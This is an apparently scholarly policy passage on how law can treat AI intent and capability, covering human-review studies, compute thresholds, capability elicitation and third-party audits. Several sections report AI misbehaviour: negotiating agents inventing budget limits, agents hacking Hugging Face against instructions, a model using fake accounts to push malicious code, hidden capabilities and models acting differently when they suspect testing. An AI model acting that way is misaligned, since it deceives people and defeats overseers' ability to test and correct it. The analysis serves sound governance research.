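From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The recruiter in the example overruled the software more than three times as often.

The time reviewers spend on each case can be better evidence of whether they really review it than how often they disagree with the machine. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, under a system that let them sign off denials in batches. No doctor can read a patient's file in that time, so those records are good evidence that the review was nominal, even if we don't know how many denials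 were wrong.

In hiring, people seem to follow software even when it is visibly skewed. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without them, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed that preference up to about 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters and nobody's career was at stake, so real recruiters might be more careful, though tiredness might make them less so.

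Human review can work, however. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, examined a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about the families, which SB 947 would not require a reviewer to have.

Staff also need to be able to disagree with the software safely. Managers who overrule it and turn out to be wrong will have to explain why, but they can blame the tool if they follow it. California's legislature tried to address this problem in medicine in 2026 by passing AB 2575. Tobey and colleagues say the bill would protect health workers' choice to override software that advises on diagnosis and treatment.

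### Passing the test on paper

A regulator might use this evidence to set a numerical threshold, for example by presuming that a review is nominal if the reviewer agrees with the software more than 95% of the time. An employer could then satisfy the rule by telling its recruiter to overturn an arbitrary six recommendations in every 100, which would make the results less accurate. The rule would also penalise an employer whose software was right 98% of the time. A minimum reading time would also be easy to satisfy, since a recruiter could leave an application open without reading it.

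A better test would be for an inspector to add 20 applications with obviously wrong recommendations to the recruiter's list and count how many the recruiter catches. A recruiter who catches 18 is probably reading the applications, and one who catches none is not. The employer would have to keep the test secret, because a recruiter who expected it might read carefully only that week. Repeated tests at unpredictable times would reduce that problem, although none of the laws described here expressly requires them.

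Functional triggers are therefore easier to prove than claims about a machine's mind, but companies can still evade them. An employer can change its weightings, add a reviewer with no time to review, or publish nothing and wait for a complaint. The best protection is to require the employer to prove that its review was real, as SB 947 does for dismissals, and to set the penalty for failing to prove it above $500.

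## Experiments on how people and AI agents fit the law's idea of intent

A rule about AI is hard to apply fairly if officials disagree about whether the same program is AI, or if jurors read the same log and disagree about whether the agent knew anything. Researchers have studied how people use words like "AI" and "knew", and one pair of experiments tested AI agents for signs of intent.

### How researchers and policy writers defined AI

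In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues sorted definitions of AI into those that compare machines with humans and those that describe a system that reasons correctly or achieves its goals. They asked 86 AI researchers to choose among four examples, and 65% chose one about reasoning or goals. But in a sample of 40 policy documents, 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents had no definition.

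Another survey by the same team produced a higher figure, 72%, but only 18 of the 98 researchers surveyed wrote a definition, so the figure represents 13 of those 18. The two coders who sorted the definitions initially agreed on only 56% of them, which suggests that the categories are hard to apply.

The researchers agreed much more about examples. In the first survey, 93% classed Siri as an AI technology, 80% classed number-plate readers as one, and nobody classed binoculars as one. They were more divided over the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% counted as AI. This gives some support to Casey and Lemley's proposal to identify robots case by case, although the disputes that reach court will more often involve borderline examples like the Roomba than clear ones like binoculars.

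These results are now mostly of historical interest. The policy documents were ethics guidelines from 2017 to 2019, not statutes. In Weitzel's later count of official documents, autonomy or decisions came up more often than imitation of humans. Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's 2019 definition partly because it made clear that an AI system's goals are human goals, the feature Weitzel criticises.

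Researchers who preferred function were also not necessarily avoiding mental-state terms, because one of the goal-based examples they could choose referred to "intelligent behaviour" and "some degree of autonomy".

### Sorting real systems under the EU AI Act

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) tested a definition together with the rules that depend on it. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, took 106 systems from a public library of business uses and asked four questions about each. Is it an AI system? Does the Act cover it? Is it prohibited? Is it high-risk? Using the drafts then under negotiation, appliedAI rated 19 systems high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited. It could not classify the other 42, or about 40%.

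Few of the terms that appliedAI struggled with described mental states. The difficult terms included "safety component", "critical infrastructure" and "task". For example, software that predicts when a machine will break down is often not part of the machine, so it is unclear whether the software can be one of the machine's components. Removing mental-state terms from a law therefore doesn't guarantee that people can apply it.

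Two newer studies use the final Act. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) asked 78 employees of a large company to classify AI systems they worked on, using an online questionnaire. The 11 employees whom the researchers watched often had trouble with the definition of "AI system" and with "safety component". Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, most often about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment. The researchers collected their data before the European Commission published its guidelines on the definition of "AI system", which might have helped with that term.

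In the observed sessions, several people treated the questionnaire item on whether a system was *intended* for a prohibited practice as a question about capability. They answered by imagining how someone could misuse the system, and often misclassified their systems as a result.

In 2026, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* tried to classify 628 German start-ups by their riskiest product. Five language models voted on each product, and two human reviewers checked the result. Sixty-nine start-ups, or 11%, couldn't be classified, and a quarter of the rest were rated high-risk. The unclassified share was 40% in the earlier study. The drop is encouraging but doesn't show that the final Act is clearer, because the two studies covered different products and used different methods.

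The institute reports that the models were 89.6% accurate. That figure is probably too high, because the reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own and the calculation leaves out the 69 hardest cases. Even so, the reviewers lowered the rating of 55 of the 197 start-ups that the models had classified as high-risk.

None of these studies measured how often people working separately reach the same answer about the same system. A regulator could measure this cheaply by giving 50 product descriptions to 20 inspectors who can't confer. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, so it could run the test with and without those guidelines.

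### Will people say that a robot "knew"?

Jurors usually decide what a defendant knew, so it matters whether ordinary people will say that a machine "knew" something. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a short story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot with AI, and knew about the pollution in some versions but not in others. The pollution either made many people ill in a dry season or hurt nobody because heavy rain diluted the fertiliser. Each participant read one of the 12 versions.

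Participants attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the employee and the company. The researchers also asked whether Jarvis merely "had information" about the pollution, which gave participants a chance to be more cautious, but they didn't favour that phrase for the robot. This fits O'Keefe and colleagues' rule of thumb that an agent knows whatever is in the text it received.

However, the story told participants that Jarvis knew, which a jury would have to work out at trial. The experiment shows that people accept the sentence "the robot knew", but it doesn't show that they would agree about when a log proves that a robot knew something. The story also described the robot as one "who can take his own decisions", which encourages readers to think of it as a person.

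Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody was hurt. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people look for a human to hold responsible after real harm. If so, jurors may be least willing to blame a machine in the cases that reach court, which would suit laws that hold its owner liable. But nobody predicted the effect, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

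### Who gets the blame when the agent chooses the method

Newer experiments describe AI systems closer to today's agents. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. About 160 people read one of three versions of the story and rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100.

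| Version | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Could foresee the outcome: AI | Could foresee the outcome: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 47 | 87 | 52 | 81 |
| User asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 | 69 | 42 |
| AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 | 69 | 41 |

The top row matches the old doctrine of the innocent agent. The manager in the soda case, who typed "get the best price you can", belongs in the middle row. Participants blamed such a user much less. They also thought the user was much less able to foresee the result, which would matter in a negligence case.

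Participants also seemed to accept following instructions as an excuse for an AI but not for a human. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants saw the human as the main cause, even if the AI had told the human to hack.

A court can't order an AI system to pay damages, so a juror who puts most of the blame on the agent may leave the victim with less. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but jurors may think of that argument themselves, so judges there would do well to tell them that it doesn't excuse the defendant. A company sued over its agent also has a reason to bring up the model's developer, because participants saw the user as less of a cause when the story mentioned the developer.

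Real jurors might behave differently because they hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, while these participants read a few paragraphs that stated exactly what the AI had decided. Carro and Lagnado also note that earlier studies had mixed results. For instance, people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers but judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare.

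### What people believe about chatbots

Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo, which found that people who see more of a mind in an AI system blame it more and the human involved less. A jury might therefore be more sympathetic to a company if its chatbot seems conscious than if it seems like a tool.

How many people believe AI has subjective experience depends heavily on the question. Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 US residents about ChatGPT, and about two-thirds attributed at least some subjective experience to it. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that heavier users attributed more. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) instead asked for the probability that any AI system had subjective experience. In May 2024, the median answer was 5% among 825 US adults and 1% among 582 AI researchers.

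These results are compatible, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels something could honestly decline to say that it definitely doesn't. But in a lawsuit about what users believe, one side could commission a survey that finds two-thirds and the other a survey that finds one in twenty.

This is a problem for rules based on what a user reasonably believes. California's SB 243 avoids most of the difficulty because its disclosure duty depends only on whether a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human. People can know they are talking to a machine and still suspect that it has feelings, so the disclosure won't correct that suspicion. A law aimed at that belief would have to specify how confident the user must be, or ban the chatbot from claiming human emotions, as New York's does for children. Such a ban can be enforced without surveying users about their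 beliefs.

Jurors may also infer from an AI system's ability that it has subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues found that most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to perform as well as a human therapist or judge, though most AI researchers disagreed. In a case about a chatbot that counselled a teenager, some jurors might take its skill as proof that it understood what it was doing.

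### Fifty coding tasks and a hundred negotiations

Courts often infer purpose from persistence. For example, a burglar who finds the door locked and tries the window probably meant to get in. Gervais and Nay, who argue that the law can apply "intent" to what machines do, tested whether AI agents persist in a similar way.

In their first experiment, an agent had to build a small web server that checks users' identities. Over 50 trials, the researchers introduced faults of random severity in random order: missing software, blocked files, network conflicts and corrupted settings. The agent rarely just repeated a command that had failed. It tried other methods, sometimes switching to another programming language. It never replaced the task with a different one, and when it gave up, it explained what had stopped it.

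Oddly, the agent succeeded most often when all four faults were present. Gervais and Nay suggest that it then abandoned the failing tools and designed something new. That is plausible, but the 50 trials were spread over several levels of severity, with few at each, so the pattern could be due to chance. A result of zero in 50 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

The second experiment had two agents negotiate a software licence 100 times. The buyer's instructions were to minimise cost, keep its options open and get access to the source code. The seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither agent had a template or a list of tactics. The agents proposed terms that nobody had given them, and they bluffed by opening with extreme offers, inventing budget ceilings and claiming cost constraints that their instructions did not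 contain. Every session ended in agreement, typically in under half the rounds allowed.

Gervais and Nay treat the agreement in all 100 sessions as evidence of structured strategy, but it could equally count against purpose. A buyer who wants a low price sometimes walks away, and an agent that always accepts a deal may just have a habit of agreeing. Which reading is right depends on whether any of the deals were worse than no deal. The researchers planned to compare the outcomes with the best available ones, but they don't report the result.

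The reported results also omit how often the agents bluffed and which model they used. This makes the experiments less useful for showing companies what to expect, which is otherwise their best use. A company that knows its agent will invent a budget limit in 60 out of 100 negotiations can hardly call the next invented limit unforeseeable. It has a better excuse if the rate is one in 100. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built and ran both experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human direction, so it would be worth having people check a sample of the logs.

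### Telling intent from following instructions

Persistence is weak evidence of intent here because the coding agent had one task and no reason to do anything else. A satnav also recalculates after every wrong turn and never changes the destination, but few people would say that it intends to get there. An agent with an aim and a program that only carries out instructions would both be expected to score zero on changes of goal. The result does show that the agent didn't quietly deliver an easier program, as a less reliable one might have, but it doesn't show whether the agent had an aim or was only carrying out instructions.

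The bluffing is more informative, since nobody asked for it. But people often say in written negotiations that their budget is fixed, and a model trained on such text might say the same whether or not it helps. Ying and colleagues' bidders lied in most sessions and rarely won, which is at least as consistent with habit as with strategy.

A better experiment would change the situation so that the explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose a purchasing agent tends to invent rival quotes.

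| Change | If it imitates how people haggle | If it lies to carry out its instructions | If it has its own aim of paying less |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that the price is fixed by law | Keeps lying | Stops | Stops |
| The owner says that price no longer matters | Keeps lying | Stops | Keeps lying |
| The owner forbids false quotes, but the agent has reason to think nobody will check | May keep lying | Stops | Keeps lying |

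Psychologists use a similar method with rats that have learned to press a lever for food. They make the food unpleasant and see whether the rats still press. A rat that stops was pressing to get the food, while one that continues was probably acting out of habit.

The fixed-price test matters most for a fraud-like rule. Following instructions doesn't exclude intent. An employee who lies to a supplier because the boss demanded a discount still means to deceive. So an agent that lies only when lying can lower the price is behaving as a human fraudster would, even if the wish for a discount came entirely from its owner. The other two tests help show who should be held responsible for the lie. If the agent stops lying when its instructions change, the owner could have prevented the lie by writing better ones. If it keeps lying, the owner's instructions were not enough, and attention should shift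 to the developer and to the owner's decision to keep using the agent.

Researchers would need to run each version many times, vary the order, and record the agent's access to the true figures, so that they don't mistake a confused agent for a dishonest one. They could adapt Gervais and Nay's negotiation for this fairly easily. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face are already an uncontrolled example of the last row, because they acknowledged that they were violating their supervisors' instructions and continued anyway.

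## Whether capabilities can be measured well enough to carry legal duties

A law that depends on what an AI system can do avoids arguments about what the system intended, but it requires someone to measure that ability. The easiest way is to use the amount of computing power used in training as a rough indicator. Direct tests reveal more, although a model may fail one only because the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out the ability.

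### Counting the operations

Laws count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a simple calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

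| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below both thresholds |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above the EU's 10^25, below the US states' 10^26 |
| An invented larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above both |

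Meta also gave its own figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the 405B model. An inspector who doubted a developer's figure could check it against the hardware and the data centre's records of how long it ran. For example, 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second take about 96 days to reach 10^26 operations.

The formula is easy to misuse because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting every parameter gives 6.0 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold, but counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10^24, which is below it. The lower figure is correct because the law counts the operations that the chips performed. An outsider who knew only the model's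 advertised size would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 18.

### Why compute is a loose guide to ability

Developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, matching a model trained today with 10^26 operations would take about 1.25 × 10^25 operations two years from now, and 10^25 about three months later.

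Small developers, however, may have gained less than the average suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the improvement they could explain to the switch to the transformer, and find that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. This does little to reassure a regulator worried about models trained with just under 10^26 operations, because those models are not small.

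Distillation weakens the link between training compute and capability much more abruptly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from the R1 reasoning model. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, not far behind R1's 79.8%. The same model reached only 47% when trained with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one training pass over them took about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the US threshold.

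The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to produce synthetic training data, but that would hardly help here because R1 used only about 3 × 10^20 operations to write the examples, on the same assumption about length. A law would cover the small model only if it also counted the compute used to train R1 or explicitly mentioned distillation, as New York's RAISE Act did before legislators amended it.

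A user can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it reason for longer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models at several levels of reasoning effort on questions that most people find easy. On its strictest measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at its highest setting, and Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 8.0% with no reasoning to 44.7%. Each model's training compute did not change. The effect varies too much between models for a simple correction, since Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting.

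Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but they call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to find models that deserve closer scrutiny. Its main advantage is that a regulator can know months ahead that a model will cross the threshold, because the developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts. Most tests of ability need a model that already exists. Outsiders can also verify compute. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), replies that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

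The filter argument seems right for the largest training runs. If crossing the threshold only obliges a developer to run tests, the developer of a harmless model above it just has to do some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is worse, because nobody has to test it, and distillation makes such models cheap to produce.

### What a failed test shows

If a model succeeds at a task, it can do the task, unless it has already seen the answer. Failure is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the wording of the question, too little time to reason, missing tools or a refusal to try. Elicitation means removing those obstacles.

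How a test should count refusals depends on its purpose. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. They counted refusals as failures, which lowered the model's score on their strictest measure from 67.4% to 63.0%. That is sensible for judging whether a product works, but it would be a serious mistake in a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, because a criminal may find a way around the refusal.

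What a model can do also depends on the software around it, known as "scaffolding". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, described scaffolding as a key factor in extending what the best systems can do, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. A model that failed an official test might pass it a year later, without further training, if someone wrote better scaffolding.

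To show that a model *can't* do something, testers need tasks that are too hard for it, and they are running out of them. In June, the evaluation group METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from those tests. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, so a court could not have reproduced it from the test scores alone.

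Evaluators also have limited time with a model, while people who want to misuse it can keep trying for as long as it is available. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

A model might also hide an ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of July, lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied the problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A few high-quality demonstrations of the task often restored the ability without the password. This result is encouraging for tasks that experts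 can demonstrate, but less so for abilities that no human has.

A statute can specify how hard a developer must try to get a model to do a task, though a failed test still wouldn't prove that the model can't do it. The statute could require the developer to report the model's best result at any reasoning effort, with the tools a user would have, after training it not to refuse, and on a stated budget. A failed test would then mean, for example, that specialists spent $500,000 and two months without getting the model to do the task. An inspector could check that claim against the engineers' logs.

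### Once, or every time?

The word "capable" doesn't specify how often a system must succeed. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four similar questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. They asked each question six times and used the results to estimate how a model would do if it tried each of the four questions four times.

| Model | Correct on a single try | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
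|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The four models score practically the same in the middle column, but in the last column the best model scores five times as high as the worst. The last measure is harsh. A single wrong answer in six tries cuts a question's score to a third, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four of the six tries avoid the mistake.

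The figures exaggerate how unreliable models are in general, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already answered wrongly. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the main questions in the final set correctly, and the researchers did not ask them the same question six times.

The measure a law should use depends on the harm. Suppose an AI system can break into a bank once in every 100 attempts. A criminal who runs it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting in at least once, if the attempts are independent and the bank doesn't react. A law on dangerous capabilities should treat that system as capable. A hospital that uses AI to read drug doses needs to measure whether the system is right every time, because one correct reading in 16 doesn't help the patients who got the other 15.

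A 50-step plan in which each step has a 97% chance of success works only 22% of the time if any mistake ruins it. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better, but reliability still matters for long plans, even those that could cause the catastrophes that the frontier-model laws address. A drafter could avoid the ambiguity of "capable of" by specifying a success rate, a number of attempts and a maximum cost instead.

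### Thresholds that models overtake

Suppose that in early 2025 a legislature had set a trigger for unusually strong mathematical ability at 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a starting score of 2%, or 24% if OpenAI's o3 model is included. By the end of the year the best score was 40.7%, which would have met the trigger.

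Forecasts are not a dependable way to set a capability threshold. In an AI Digest survey analysed by Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right, but the median for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low. A legislature would not have known in advance which forecast to trust.

A test can hardly distinguish a good model from a much better one once both score above 90%. To address this problem, researchers built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that models already exceeded 90% on popular older benchmarks. The new exam soon started to become outdated too, with Google's Gemini 3 scoring 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

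A threshold can still be right after many models have passed it. If a score of 40% marked the point where a model became dangerous, the law should cover every model above it. But legislators often choose a number because only the best current models exceed it, and a year later that number no longer singles out the best models.

Companies' own thresholds have the same problem. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company's best task-based tests for this have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to be informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.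 Anthropic also revised the threshold in its risk report. If a ban or a large fine had depended on whether the models had crossed it, a judge would have had to decide.

### Testing what a model tends to do

A capability test shows what a model can do, and nearly every capable model can do something harmful. Regulators therefore also want to know a model's tendencies, such as whether it will deceive users or get around its developer's controls, but tests of tendencies are even weaker than capability tests.

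In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's August report, on the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend (misalignment). They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

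If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, the case for their safety weakens with each new model. A regulator who accepted that case in July would have to reassess it in January, and would need good capability tests to do so.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, raised a similar worry about Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4, asking whether the company would have observed the same things if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. A test provides evidence only if an aligned model and a misaligned one would produce different results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks.

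AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a model it tested before release often considered whether it was being tested. That makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. In an earlier AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The two explanations predict different behaviour once customers have the models.

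This brings back questions about goals and beliefs, though in a more manageable form. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a useful comparison. Their software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, without having to decide whether a car can believe it is being tested.

AI testers can compare a model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, much as the proposed experiments on invented quotes would vary an agent's circumstances. If the model breaks rules equally often in both, whether it suspects a test doesn't matter to a regulator. If it breaks them more often in ordinary use, the regulator can act on the difference without a theory of the model's mind.

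The comparison is limited because Volkswagen's engineers had written the conditions for detecting a test into the software, where investigators could eventually find them. Nobody writes a list of the cues that make a language model suspect a test, and testers may not notice one in their "ordinary" conversations. They therefore have to look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning or internal calculations. To say that the model suspected a test is to attribute to it something like a belief in the functionalist's sense, a state that affects what it does next. Searle could deny that this was a real belief, but the regulator would still have the same reason to distrust the test result.

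The evidence for such claims may also get worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Combining and revising thresholds

Regulators can respond to weak measurements by using several. The AI Act already does this when the European Commission considers whether to designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. An annex lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users.

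How a law combines the indicators matters more than how many it has. A law that covers models meeting any one indicator is harder to evade than a law that requires all of them, which a developer can escape by failing just one. For example, a law could cover a model if it exceeds a compute threshold, if its developer distilled it from a covered model, or if it scores within five points of a covered model on a test that the regulator keeps secret. Either of the last two conditions would cover a strong model distilled from a covered one. If officials instead weigh the indicators case by case, companies will find the result as hard to predict as under Gervais and Nay's five factors for intent.

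Letting a regulator revise thresholds helps keep them current, but annual revisions may be too slow. On FrontierMath, one model raised the best score from 2% to 24%. A regulator could revise the threshold after every major release or define it relative to the best models available. Relative thresholds keep the number of covered companies manageable but, like the EU's "high-impact capabilities", can stop covering a model once better models appear, even though it is no safer than before. They therefore suit reporting duties better than bans. A power to revise thresholds also lets a government that dislikes regulation raise them until they cover nobody, so the legislature should limit how far they can move without a vote.

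### Who checks the tests

Outside auditors can find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to mention. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that the February 2026 edition of the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

But METR works on terms that Anthropic agreed to. For the October review of misalignment, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check how it reached them.

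*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised evaluators access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR is too small, that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last objection matters most for a legislator, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors if it dislikes their findings.

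A law could fix much of this by guaranteeing auditors access, paying them from a levy on the whole industry, barring them from auditing close friends, and sending the full report to the regulator even if the public sees a redacted one. A deeper problem is that auditors need something definite to audit, and Cotra warns that companies don't make standardised claims about loss-of-control risk that anyone could cleanly verify.

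### Duties on the company

The remaining option is to attach duties to the developer instead of each model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with triggers such as a company's spending on AI research and development. A company above the threshold would have to secure its systems, monitor its agents, report incidents and assess its risks regularly, whichever models it ran.

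The case for assessing AI companies periodically, instead of testing each model at release, has become stronger as more of the risk arises before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge during development. In mid-July, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally, so a duty to test models at release would not have applied to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies used themselves. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that periodically assessing a whole company looks "much more promising" for misalignment than assessing one model when it goes on sale.

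Spending is also a better trigger than the revenue test in the US state laws, because it would cover a well-funded start-up that had sold nothing. Accountants already audit spending, and the figure remains meaningful when training methods change, though inflation and falling chip prices would slowly change what a given sum buys.

However, spending is still a proxy, and it misses small developers. A team that distils a dangerous model for $2 million would escape every duty, so company-based rules need a capability trigger to cover such cases. Large companies would still need to test their models, because a developer that must take precautions "proportionate to the risk" has to find out what its models can do, and it has an incentive not to test thoroughly.

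The law can reduce that incentive by deciding in advance who bears the uncertainty. If a large developer's tests can't show that a model is below a dangerous level, as METR's tests couldn't for Mythos 5, the law could require the developer to take the precautions for a model above that level until better tests exist. This would be expensive for companies whose models are harmless, but it would give them a reason to pay for harder tests.
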